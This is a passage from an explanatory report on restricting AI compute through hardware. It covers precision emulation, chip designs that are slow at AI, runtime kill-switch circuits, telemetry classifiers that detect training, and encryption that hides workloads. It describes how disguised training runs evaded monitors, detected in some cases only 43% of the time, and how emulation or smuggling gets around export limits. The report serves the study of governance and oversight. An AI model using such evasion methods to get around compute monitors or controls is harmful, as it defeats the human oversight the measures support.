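The only number from 0 to 503 that leaves remainders of 6, 7 and 4 is 391, which is the right answer. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees this as long as no two divisors share a common factor and the product of the divisors (here 504) is larger than the range of possible answers. The method works for sums as well as products, so it also works for whole matrices.

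For double precision, the program first scales each row and column so that the entries become whole numbers below 2⁵³. The product of two such numbers is less than 2¹⁰⁶. An entry of the answer that sums 16,384 (2¹⁴) of these products stays below 2¹²⁰, and allowing for negative numbers doubles the range to 2¹²¹. An 8-bit unit can handle divisors up to 256 (2⁸). Fifteen such divisors multiply to at most 2¹²⁰, so the scheme needs 16. One double-precision matrix product therefore becomes 16 products of 8-bit matrices, plus some work to convert the numbers and reassemble the answer.

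On the B200, computing 16 products on units 112 times as fast as the native circuits should be about 7 times faster overall, but the conversions take up some of this gain. Nvidia (2026) reports that the version in cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic, runs 3.9 times faster than native double precision on the GB200 and 5.5 times faster on its newer Vera Rubin system. Whole programs gain less, with a quantum chemistry calculation running 1.4 times faster on the GB200 and 2 times faster on Vera Rubin.

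Nvidia's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* announced cuBLAS's first double-precision emulation in October 2025. The library automatically switches back to the native circuits when emulation would not help. Mukunoki (2025) had already shown, in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, how to compute double-precision matrix products without 64-bit floating-point instructions.

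Nvidia's B300 has very little 64-bit capacity and a reduced 8-bit integer rate. For large matrices, the integer units limit the speed of the usual Ozaki method (*Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery*, 2026), so reducing their rate should slow emulation. In *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026) used the chip's 4-bit floating-point units instead. This took 59 small products where the 8-bit method needs 16, but it still ran up to 83 times faster than the native 64-bit circuits. They tested square matrices with 8,192 to 32,768 rows and counted a timing only if the result agreed closely with the native one. Weakening both the 64-bit and the integer units would therefore not have been enough to keep scientists off this chip, at least for large matrix products.

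Mazumder and colleagues note that for small matrices the conversions take a larger share of the time, and that the method can be less accurate than native arithmetic when a few entries in a row are much larger than the rest. AMD's rival MI430X accelerator keeps fast double-precision circuits. AMD says that Ozaki schemes suit less than 10% of scientific computing workloads and triple the memory they use (Kampman, 2026, *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*). Both AMD and Nvidia have a commercial interest in the question. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* describes a project to find out when the method is safe and when its "hidden" drawbacks outweigh a speed-up of up to 13.2 times.

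For work limited by arithmetic, the slowdown is roughly the number of substitute operations needed for each original one, multiplied by the speed of the missing unit and divided by the speed of the substitute. For double precision on the B200, that is 16 × 40 ÷ 4,500, or 0.14. For 16-bit matrix work on an H100 without its matrix units, it is 1 × 989 ÷ 67, or 14.8. Removing a circuit restricts a chip only if nothing else on the chip is fast enough to take over its work. AI training already uses the fastest units, so removing them does slow it down.

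### Who can pay

If a 100-fold slowdown raises the price of the training run from $190 million to $19 billion, a private firm competing with unrestricted rivals would almost certainly give up, because it has to earn its money back. A government that wants a model for military or intelligence purposes does not need a commercial return, so it may be willing to pay that much.

The H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, offered about a third as much peak computation per dollar as the H100, by Epoch AI's figures. Buyers still spent between $1.75 billion and $4.43 billion on it every quarter from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2025, about $18 billion in all, so a threefold penalty did not amount to a ban. The penalty may have been smaller in practice, since peak computation ignores memory speed, and these purchases don't show whether anyone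 would accept a hundredfold penalty.

At the higher slowdown factors, chip supply, construction time and electricity use are obstacles as well as cost. Epoch AI found that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so few others could gather 3 million chips at any price. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build. The fleet needed to offset a 1,000-fold slowdown would use as much electricity as 26 million American homes, so no government could build it in secret.

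A buyer also has alternatives to emulation. If smuggled chips cost three times the normal price, nobody would accept a 100-fold slowdown on legal ones. The 450,000 chips reportedly smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 would finish the example run in under a week if they all matched the H100. Evading a restriction therefore costs only as much as the cheapest way around it, and a very large slowdown adds nothing if buyers can easily get smuggled chips.

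### A ban or a delay?

People who regard a large enough slowdown as a ban can point to encryption. Anybody can read a message locked with a 128-bit key by trying every key, but at a billion billion keys a second, trying them all would take about ten trillion years, so in practice the message stays unread. A regulator cares whether the forbidden computation happens, and a training run that would take 264 years does not happen.

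This argument applies poorly to hardware, where the available slowdowns are tiny by comparison and cheaper computation offsets them over time. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. If restricted chips improve at the same rate, a run slowed by a factor of 5 will cost the same in four years as the unrestricted run costs today. A slowdown of 100 would take between 9 and 15 years to offset, given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate, and a slowdown of 1,000 about 17 years. Better emulators and more efficient training methods would shorten these times. The cost is also paid only once, because a finished model can be copied.

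A delay can still be valuable to a government trying to keep a lead over a competitor. Epoch AI finds that the computation used for frontier training has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A developer that spends as much as its rivals but is slowed 100-fold has a hundredth of their computation, which is what they were using 2.9 years ago. As long as the trend and the restriction both last, that developer stays 2.9 years behind. With a 1,000-fold slowdown, it would stay 4.3 years behind.

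If a government wants to keep a particular dangerous capability out of everyone's hands, any slowdown in the table would only delay access, because the computation required stays the same while hardware gets cheaper. With performance per dollar improving 49% a year, the 14.8-fold penalty for losing the H100's matrix units would be offset in about seven years. To keep the 10²⁶ FLOP run above its present price of $190 million for 20 years, a regulator would need an initial slowdown of about 2,900-fold.

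## Can a chip be designed to do one kind of work well and another badly?

Removing a chip's matrix units slows AI, but it also slows anything else that uses them. A designer could instead give the chip plenty of what games need and little of what language models need. This works only if games and language models depend on different parts of the chip.

### Arithmetic, memory and the two phases of inference

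A chip can do arithmetic only on numbers that have reached its arithmetic units. Most of those numbers start in main memory, which is large but slow. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that arrive each second, and latency is the delay between requesting a number and receiving it. A cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that keeps copies of recently used numbers, so the chip does not have to fetch them from main memory again.

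A well-written program calculates and fetches data at the same time, so whichever takes longer sets the running time:

time ≈ the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes fetched ÷ memory bandwidth)

Inference has two phases that differ in this respect. In prefill, a language model processes all the tokens of the user's prompt together. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The table below is for Llama 3.1 8B running on an H100. The model's weights take up 16 gigabytes, and the chip can fetch about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The table leaves out the intermediate results stored for earlier tokens.

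| Phase | Tokens processed together | Time for arithmetic | Time to fetch the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, one user | 1 | 0.016 ms | 4.8 ms |
| Decode, 128 users at once | 128 | 2.1 ms | 4.8 ms |
| Prefill, 4,096-token prompt | 4,096 | 66 ms | 4.8 ms |

Halving the chip's arithmetic speed would double the time for prefill and leave decode unchanged, while halving its memory bandwidth would do the reverse. The two times are equal at about 300 tokens.

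Latency also slows decode more than prefill. Prefill involves so much arithmetic that the chip can work on one part while it waits for the data for another, but during decode it often has no other work to do. A cache large enough to hold blocks of a matrix helps prefill much more than decode, because prefill uses each block many times while decode uses each weight only briefly. Training probably behaves more like prefill, because it also processes many tokens together.

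### Chips that are good only at AI

Some hardware already does AI well and most other work badly. The Neural Engine, an AI unit in Apple's consumer processors, is fast at matrix arithmetic, but the number of steps must be set in advance. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) sorts common numerical methods by whether they fit the unit. For example, the unit can repeat a calculation 50 times, but it can't keep repeating it until the answer is accurate enough. Factorising a matrix, a standard step in solving equations, fits only if the matrix has no more than about 32 rows.

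On the Neural Engine, the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, has no advantage over direct matrix multiplication, even though it needs far fewer operations. For N = 2,048 samples, the direct method multiplies the signal by a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, which takes about 4.2 million multiplications. The fast method needs a number of operations roughly proportional to N log₂ N, or about 23,000.

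Designing a chip that is good at other work and bad at AI is harder than the reverse. Language models mostly need large, regular matrix multiplications, and a chip that can handle the less predictable work in a game usually has the arithmetic units for those too. The designer therefore has to look for something that language models need much more of than games do, such as memory bandwidth or cache.

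### Designing chips around a rule

Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, studied how much freedom American export rules leave chip designers. The rules have limited a chip's peak arithmetic speed, that speed relative to the chip's area, and the bandwidth of its links to other devices. Ning and Wentzlaff searched the designs that comply for those that run language models fastest. Such a search doesn't require building any chips. *LLMCompass* (2024), for example, describes a tool that estimates a proposed chip's area and its speed on a language model from a description of the chip.

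Compared with a restricted device, the best designs were 4% faster at prefill and 27% faster at decode. The formula above suggests that decode gained more because a cap on arithmetic speed directly limits prefill but still lets designers speed up decode by improving the memory system.

Ning and Wentzlaff argue that regulators should limit architectural features as well as peak arithmetic speed. Two chips with the same peak can run a language model at very different speeds, so the peak alone is a poor guide to what a permitted chip can do. Adding architectural limits made the range of speeds up to 42.4 times narrower. For example, if chips that met the arithmetic limit took anywhere from 10 to 52.4 milliseconds to produce a token, the added limits could leave chips whose times differ by only one millisecond. This would make the effect of a rule much easier to predict, but the permitted chips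 could still all be fast at AI.

How well a restriction works also depends on which feature it limits. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay below the limit on links between chips, and both still offered "considerable capabilities", according to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Ning and Wentzlaff also propose rules that would lead to gaming chips with inherently limited AI performance. The rules would depend on a chip's architecture instead of on whether its maker markets it for data centres. Under the present rules, which do consider marketing, chips not meant for data centres can qualify for a licence exception, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under the proposed rules, the maker of a gaming chip could satisfy the regulator without a limiter like the one Nvidia used against cryptocurrency mining, because the chip would be slow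 at AI work without having to detect it.

### Slowing a chip while it runs

The circuits that Ma and Forzani propose would leave a chip at full speed until someone triggered them. To find out which resources to restrict, they simulated an A100, a data-centre GPU Nvidia launched in 2020, running matrix multiplications typical of prefill and decode. They cut one resource at a time to an eighth of its normal level, or made one delay eight times longer. The A100's level-2 (L2) cache serves the whole chip, and its shared memory is a smaller store inside each core.

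| Change to the simulated chip | Fall in prefill performance | Fall in decode performance |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache cut to an eighth | 80% | 3% |
| L2 latency eight times longer | 3% | 80% |
| L2 bandwidth cut to an eighth | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory bandwidth cut to an eighth | 63% | 17% |
| Main-memory bandwidth cut to an eighth | 34% | 51% |
| Clock of the on-chip network cut to an eighth | 87% | 59% |

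A fall of 80% is a slowdown factor of 5. A smaller cache forced prefill to fetch the same data repeatedly but hardly affected decode. Longer L2 latency slowed decode but hardly affected prefill, which had enough other work to fill the wait. Slowing the on-chip network's clock had the largest effect on prefill, but Ma and Forzani left clock speeds out of their final design because changing them affects other programs too.

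The limit on shared memory came from *The AI Kill Switch* (2026), an undergraduate thesis by Malek, one of their co-authors. Malek designed a circuit that reduces the number of memory banks a core can use while the chip is running. With fewer banks, the core can read fewer numbers at once.

A restriction on one resource would miss some AI work. The latency limit works best when the chip processes few tokens together, and the other limits in the final design work best when it processes many. The changeover comes between about 512 and 1,024 tokens. Combining limits can help. A smaller cache sends more requests to main memory, so also slowing main memory reduces prefill performance by more than the separate effects would suggest. Most other pairs of limits overlap, so the second limit has less effect than it would alone.

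Ma and Forzani estimated the effect on three complete models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, by adding up the simulated times of their main operations, and found the same overall pattern. The added circuits would be tiny relative to a GPU. The cache limit, the slowest restriction to take effect, needed about 80,000 clock cycles, or about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake.

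A fivefold slowdown might give somebody trying to stop a misbehaving model useful time to investigate. Ma and Forzani did not test training, but a slowdown of that size would be a weak ban on it because a large developer could tolerate the delay.

Their design also assumes that even an attacker who controls all the software and has the chip in hand cannot change its circuits or forge the signal that triggers the slowdown. This assumption matters more here than for a gaming chip with a permanently small cache, because that chip would have no disabled cache to switch back on.

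### How much would other work suffer?

A restriction is selective only if it slows the unwanted work much more than the permitted work. Ma and Forzani tested this with six programs from Nvidia's sample code, covering scientific computing, graphics and converting data formats. The three L2 limits slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language-model operations. The shared-memory limit had the same effect on all but one program, a simulation that repeatedly updates each point on a grid from its neighbours. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly all the programs as well as the AI work.

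These results are encouraging, but sample programs are much simpler than a commercial game, which may use many different kinds of calculation to draw one frame. The abstract of Ning and Wentzlaff's paper reports speeds for language models but not for games. The maker of a restricted gaming chip would want to know how many frames per second the chip lost on popular games, and a regulator would want to compare that loss with the slowdown in AI. Without those figures, it is hard to say whether players would accept the chip.

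### Would new software regain the speed?

Programmers usually write AI software for the chips they have, so a slowdown measured with existing software may shrink once they adapt it. Ma and Forzani expect any further improvement to be marginal, because their tests used highly optimised matrix and attention programs that already divide up the work to suit the hardware. They did not test programs rewritten for the restricted chip.

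For some limits, theory gives a minimum slowdown that no rewriting can remove. Hong and Kung proved in 1981 that the standard method of multiplying two n × n matrices must move an amount of data at least proportional to n³ ÷ √S, where S is the size of the fast memory. Cutting S to an eighth therefore raises the minimum traffic by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This slows the job only if moving data becomes the bottleneck, and even then the guaranteed slowdown is at most the same factor, well below the factor of 5 in the simulation. The theorem therefore does not rule out better software, although it does not show that anybody could write it.

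Decode has a simpler minimum because the chip must fetch the weights at least once per step, but compression can reduce the number of bytes it fetches. Gerogiannis, Eyerman and colleagues, at the University of Illinois and Intel, report that developers already compress weights to ease the memory bottleneck. The chip must then expand the weights before multiplying them, and doing this in software gave only modest performance on the processors they studied. Compression could therefore recover some of the speed lost to a bandwidth limit, but only if the chip had enough spare capacity to expand the weights.

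### When games and ordinary processors use AI

Separating games from AI is becoming harder because games now contain neural networks. Nvidia's DLSS draws a game at low resolution, then sharpens the picture with a neural network that runs on the same kind of matrix units that speed up language models. Suppose a game runs at 60 frames a second and spends a tenth of each frame's time on its neural network. If losing the matrix units made that network 7.4 times slower, the factor calculated earlier for the H100, each frame would take 0.9 + 0.74 = 1.64 times as long, and the game would drop to about 37 frames a second.

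Researchers are also finding uses for graphics circuits in AI. The programme of the computer architecture conference ISCA (2026) includes a paper on using a GPU's raster hardware, which normally handles the last stage of drawing pixels, to help chips exchange AI data. Another paper proposes reusing video-compression hardware to speed up models that work with images and text. Both proposals suggest that a designer cannot assume a circuit made for pictures is useless for AI, though neither would let these circuits replace matrix units.

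Ordinary processors pose a larger problem for regulators, because many now have matrix units inside their cores. CSET's *A Growing Yard* cites the South Korean cloud company Naver as an early example of a customer replacing Nvidia GPUs with Intel's Xeon processors for some AI applications. CSET found that relatively few ordinary processors were powerful enough to meet the export thresholds for AI chips, and most of those had reached volume production only in 2024. It expected the proportion to grow as manufacturing improved and customers demanded faster matrix arithmetic. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that AI training and inference now use data-centre processors more intensively, though the processors may not be doing the matrix multiplications themselves.

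When CSET wrote, the US government had not said whether its AI chip controls should apply to general-purpose processors. Covering general-purpose processors would restrict the hardware that runs databases and websites, but exempting them would leave a growing supply of AI hardware outside the rules. A regulator could ask manufacturers to leave out the matrix units, but customers who bought the processors for ordinary business software would then lose any AI features that depend on those units.

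## Can a chip recognise the computation it is running?

Instead of removing the matrix units from ordinary processors, a regulator could rely on a limiter that checks what each chip is doing, like Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining. The limiter can examine a program before it runs or monitor the chip during the run. Examining programs has a limit that no engineering can remove.

### Rice's theorem

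In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice, a doctoral student at Syracuse University, proved that no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has a given non-trivial property of what programs compute. What a program computes is the output, if any, that it gives for each input. A property of this behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

"Given a data set, this program returns a trained language model" is a property of this kind. The theorem does not cover "this program contains a multiplication instruction", because that concerns how the program is written, and a checker can settle it by reading the text. It also does not cover "this program runs for more than a million steps when given the number 5", which a checker can settle by running the program on that input for a million steps.

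The proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a procedure H could always decide this correctly. Somebody could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D loops for ever if H returns "stops", and stops if H returns "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H returns "runs for ever", so H is wrong about D. Since a D can be built for any H, every such procedure is wrong about at least one program.

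Now suppose somebody had a perfect checker for training programs. To find out whether some program A stops on an input i, they would write a new program, T, which takes a data set and does two things:

1. It runs A on i and throws away the result.
2. It trains a model on the data set and returns the model.

If A stops on i, T goes on to train a model, so T is a training program. If A never stops, T never returns anything, so T is not a training program. The checker's answer about T would settle whether A stops on i. This would work for every A and i and would solve the halting problem, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

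The argument isn't specific to training. Step 2 could be a different job, as long as a program that never returns anything lacks the property in question. If such a program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

The theorem does not strictly apply to a real chip, because the chip's memory is finite. A checker could run the program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, and so would loop for ever. But even a tiny processor has far too many possible states for this to be practical, and checking a training program by running it to the end would mean doing the training.

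### What the theorem leaves open

Any checker that always gives an answer must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, its designer could correct them all with a list of exceptions, but no checker can be right about every program. People might never write the programs it gets wrong, though, so a checker could still be right about nearly everything they run.

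A checker can also avoid ever accepting a forbidden program by rejecting every program it cannot classify. Compilers for many programming languages similarly reject a program that might try to add a number to a piece of text, even if that line would never run. Programmers accept this because they can usually rewrite the line. A chip with a similar rule would run only programs written in an easily checked form, and it would reject some harmless ones. Requiring developers to declare their programs in advance would be stricter still.

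A third approach is to measure a program's physical effects instead of analysing its meaning. A running chip draws power, warms up and fills its memory, and these effects differ between workloads. Rice's theorem is about predicting what a program would do with every possible input. A limiter has an easier task, because it only has to detect that one particular run looks like training, and it has plenty of time to do so if the run lasts for months.

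### Recognising training from power and memory use

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this approach so far, with 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and rendering.

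Once a second, the researchers recorded nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide: power draw, temperature, memory in use, how busy the cores and the memory were, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. None of these exposes the program, the weights or the training data, and collecting them does not measurably slow the chip. A random forest classifier then used 30 seconds of readings at a time to detect whether the GPU was training a model. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the data. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs left out of its training data.

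Rahman and Tajdari also measured the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic for 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. The prefill phase of inference came especially close to training. This ratio alone would not have been enough to identify training, so the classifier also had to use changes in the readings over time.

The classifier worked well on GPU models it wasn't trained on. When trained on any eight of the nine models and tested on the remaining one, it was at least 99% accurate on ordinary workloads.

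Disguised workloads were harder to classify. In 421 of the training runs, Rahman and Tajdari acted as a developer trying to make training look like something else. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and retrained the classifier on them. To estimate the classifier's accuracy on new disguises, they trained it without each of the 20 families of disguise in turn and tested it on the omitted family. Accuracy averaged 92.2%, but in the hardest cases, where the evader had studied the inner workings of an earlier classifier, it was 87% for one family and 43% for another.

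After retraining on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught that disguise every time. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage. This seems right for disguises a regulator has found, but an evader whose disguise works has a strong reason to keep it secret.

They also argue that training can never look entirely like inference, because it takes about three times as much computation, and so energy, for the same number of tokens. But the monitor does not have the token count. Inference on three times as much text would use about as much energy as training, so total energy alone cannot distinguish the two.

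Their results for several chips working together are more reassuring for a regulator. In tests on single machines with up to eight GPUs, they detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used more than one GPU, partly because the chips have to exchange data in a recognisable pattern. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips, which gives the monitor many more chances to detect it, but nobody has tested the classifier at that scale.

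In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) got similar results by measuring from outside the chip. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the weights.

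Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises. A classifier trained on three of them caught at least 99% of recordings of the fourth, except for one disguise, for which it caught only 48% to 88%. An additional rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, a slowdown factor of about 1.4 to 3.3. A developer with money to spare could tolerate that, as with the other small slowdowns discussed earlier.

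More detailed readings do not necessarily give a better monitor. Rahman and Tajdari compare their method with WAVE, which uses 24 internal performance counters to identify which family of AI model a chip is running. WAVE was right 87% to 93% of the time, but collecting the counters made the work take 13 to 54 times as long, which would rule out continuous monitoring. The two methods' accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because identifying a model family is a different task from detecting training.

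### Can a regulator trust the readings?

Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody has tampered with the readings, which is a large assumption on today's chips. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use, and whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters. A better classifier does not help if the operator can send it false readings.

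Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for protecting the sensor readings all the way from the chip to the regulator. The chip would have to read its sensors in a way its owner could not alter, sign the readings so that nobody could replace them in transit, and prove that the monitoring software was genuine. They leave the design of this hardware to others.

An external probe avoids forged readings because the regulator owns it. But somebody has to install it and stop the operator from interfering with it, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably require inspectors to be on site continuously. They also tested only one GPU, so a regulator could not assume the same classifier would work across a data centre.

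Monfared and colleagues studied what a regulator could learn about a chip's use without trusting the chip or its host. Their method sends the GPU a new problem, such as multiplying large matrices of random numbers, and times the answer. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer arrives late. The delay is evidence of how heavily the chip is being used, but a weather simulation could cause the same delay as training, so the method would be a poor basis for a limiter aimed only at training.

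### False alarms

Even if the readings haven't been falsified, a classifier with 98.2% accuracy can produce mostly false alarms when forbidden jobs are rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else (its false-positive rate). If a data centre runs 10,000 jobs and 10 of them are forbidden training, the classifier would catch nearly all 10. It would also flag about 306 of the other 9,990 jobs (9,990 × 0.0306), so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

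In the study, 97.4% of the alarms were correct, because more than half of the data came from training. The difference is entirely due to the base rate, meaning how common training was. A data centre where half the jobs were training would get results similar to the study's. On a gaming chip, far fewer of the alarms would be correct, since hardly any owners would be training models.

False alarms also matter more for a limiter than for an inspector. An inspector can investigate 316 alarms and dismiss the 306 false ones, but a limiter acts automatically, so it would wrongly slow or stop the work of 306 customers.

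One remedy is a stricter threshold. The classifier outputs a probability that a job is training, and its user can choose how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more training. Another remedy is to run a second check on only the flagged jobs. The table compares the two, using invented figures of 90% recall and 0.1% false positives for the stricter threshold. The second check has the same error rates as the first check but errs independently.

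| Method | Training jobs caught, out of 10 | Innocent jobs flagged, out of 9,990 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9.9 | 306 | 3% |
| Stricter threshold | 9.0 | 10 | 47% |
| Classifier plus second check | 9.8 | 9 | 51% |

The apparent benefit of the second check depends on the two checks making independent mistakes. The same innocent program might well fool both an external power probe and the chip's own power reading, and the second check would then clear fewer wrongly flagged customers. Requiring both checks to agree also helps anyone who can disguise their work. If each check independently caught only 43% of disguised training jobs, the two together would catch about 18%.

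The calculation also treats each job as a single 30-second sample, the unit for which the study reports its error rates. An hour-long job contains 120 such samples. If the errors were independent, a limiter that acted on the first alarm would interrupt about 98% of permitted hour-long jobs, while one that waited until more than half of the samples looked like training would hardly ever interrupt one. In practice the errors are probably not independent, because a program that resembles training in one minute is likely to resemble it in the next. Waiting would then prevent interruptions from occasional false alarms, but the limiter would still interrupt a few permitted programs every time they ran.

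### Computing on encrypted data

A chip could also try to recognise a workload from its data, for example by checking whether the numbers represent text or a weather map. Encryption can prevent this. A computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it, but homomorphic encryption lets it calculate with data while it is still encrypted.

A toy version works for addition. Suppose a customer wants a remote computer to add 17 and 25 without learning either number. The customer picks two secret numbers, 640 and 815, and sends 17 + 640 = 657 and 25 + 815 = 840. The computer returns their sum, 1,497. The customer subtracts 640 + 815 = 1,455 and gets 42.

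Fully homomorphic encryption uses much more elaborate mathematics to allow multiplication as well. Programs approximate the other functions in a language model with additions and multiplications. After a limited number of multiplications, the program has to refresh the data with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. The chip never has the key, so a limiter inspecting the encrypted data could not tell what it represented.

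*FHECore* (Daksha, Guzelhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that computing on encrypted data is between 100 and 100,000 times slower, even for simple functions. Recent results for Llama 3 8B are towards the upper end of that range. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 94.5 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight H100s. Without encryption, one H100 could process that many tokens in about 4.8 milliseconds, by the estimate in the previous section. The slowdown on one H100 is therefore about 20,000 times, or somewhat less in practice, because the estimate assumes an ideal speed that no real program reaches.

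Writing the answer is just as slow. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) took just under 100 seconds on a GPU for each token of output, so a 100-token answer would take nearly three hours. Encrypted computing also needs far more memory. In *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the same model needed 112 terabytes, about 7,000 times the size of its ordinary weights, before compression shrank the data about a hundredfold.

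Encrypted training is at a much earlier stage. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a network with about 6,800 weights to recognise handwritten digits. It reached 90.35% accuracy, almost the same as an unencrypted copy, but training took 49 minutes on a GPU. By the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per example, the same training without encryption would take about 2 billion FLOP, or two seconds on an ordinary processor doing a billion FLOP per second.

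If encryption slowed a frontier training run by a factor of 20,000, the 96-day run on 30,000 chips would take about 5,300 years. All 16 million AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 would need about ten years. The factor for training could well be higher, because the Llama systems left the model's weights unencrypted, while Mihara encrypted them too.

These slowdowns are shrinking. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues) reported 366.4 seconds for a 128-token prompt on one H100, nearly four times as long as You and colleagues reported in November. Special hardware could help more. Intel has demonstrated its Heracles chip doing the underlying arithmetic 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor, according to *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* (Tom's Hardware). GPUs are already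 much faster than such processors at this work, so the gain over a GPU would be smaller. A regulator could restrict the sale of chips like Heracles separately.

Encryption hides the data, but a monitor can still detect a good deal about the computation. In Mihara's system, the network's shape, the order of operations, the timing and the resource use all remain visible. Jayashankar and colleagues accept that an observer might work out which model is running and how long the prompt is. Encrypted programs may also be easy to spot as a group, because they repeat the same few routines. Daksha and colleagues found that one of these, the number theoretic transform, took up 66% of the running time across four test programs.

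A chip could therefore probably detect encrypted computation without identifying its purpose. A cautious regulator might want chips to block all such computation, but that would also stop hospitals and banks from using it to protect their records. As long as encryption still slows computation by a factor of thousands, the regulator could allow it at little risk, because hardly anyone could afford to train a frontier model that way.

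## Can a different algorithm reach the same result?

A user can sometimes get around a restriction by algorithmic substitution, which means reaching the same result by a different procedure that the restriction does not cover. Encryption, by contrast, hides a computation's data but leaves the procedure largely the same.

Different algorithms can multiply the same two numbers. The school method for 47 × 63 takes four small multiplications: 4 × 6, 4 × 3, 7 × 6 and 7 × 3. A faster method takes three: the first digits (4 × 6 = 24), the last digits (7 × 3 = 21), and the sums of each number's digits (11 × 9 = 99). Subtracting 24 and 21 from 99 leaves 54, the middle part of the answer, and 2,400 + 540 + 21 = 2,961. For numbers with n digits, repeating this on smaller and smaller pieces reduces the number of small multiplications from n² to about n^1.58. In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov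 conjectured that nobody could do better than n². Anatoly Karatsuba, a student, found the faster method within about a week.

A ban on one procedure prevents the result only if every other procedure that produces it is also banned or too slow. A later section describes how Ronald Rivest and Daniel Bernstein used this gap against the encryption rules of the 1990s. To be sure that a ban has no such gap, a regulator would need to prove that every permitted program, including those nobody has written yet, either cannot produce the result or is too slow.

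### When assumed hardness fails

Such proofs are rare, and theorists often rely on unproved assumptions instead. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, acknowledged in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that some of these assumptions might be false, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

One of the best known was the exponential time hypothesis, which dates from 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each with three parts. The task is to find out whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ attempts, about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis said that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Roughly, each extra variable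 multiplies the time by at least some fixed factor greater than one.

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-written proof that this is false. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm's exponent grows in proportion to n log log n ÷ √(log n), which is slower than n. The factor for each extra variable therefore gets closer and closer to 1. Two other widely held assumptions failed at about the same time, when Anthropic published faster algorithms for both:

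| Problem | Assumed minimum time | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM: do any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero? | about n² | n^1.9992 |
| All-pairs shortest paths: what is the shortest route between every two of n points? | about n³ | n^2.9995 |

In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch counts the Unique Games Conjecture as the one success among his four favourite assumptions because it turned out to be true.

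None of this makes a real puzzle much easier. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n². Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for other famous hard problems, such as finding the travelling salesman's shortest tour. Results that depended on the hypothesis could still be true.

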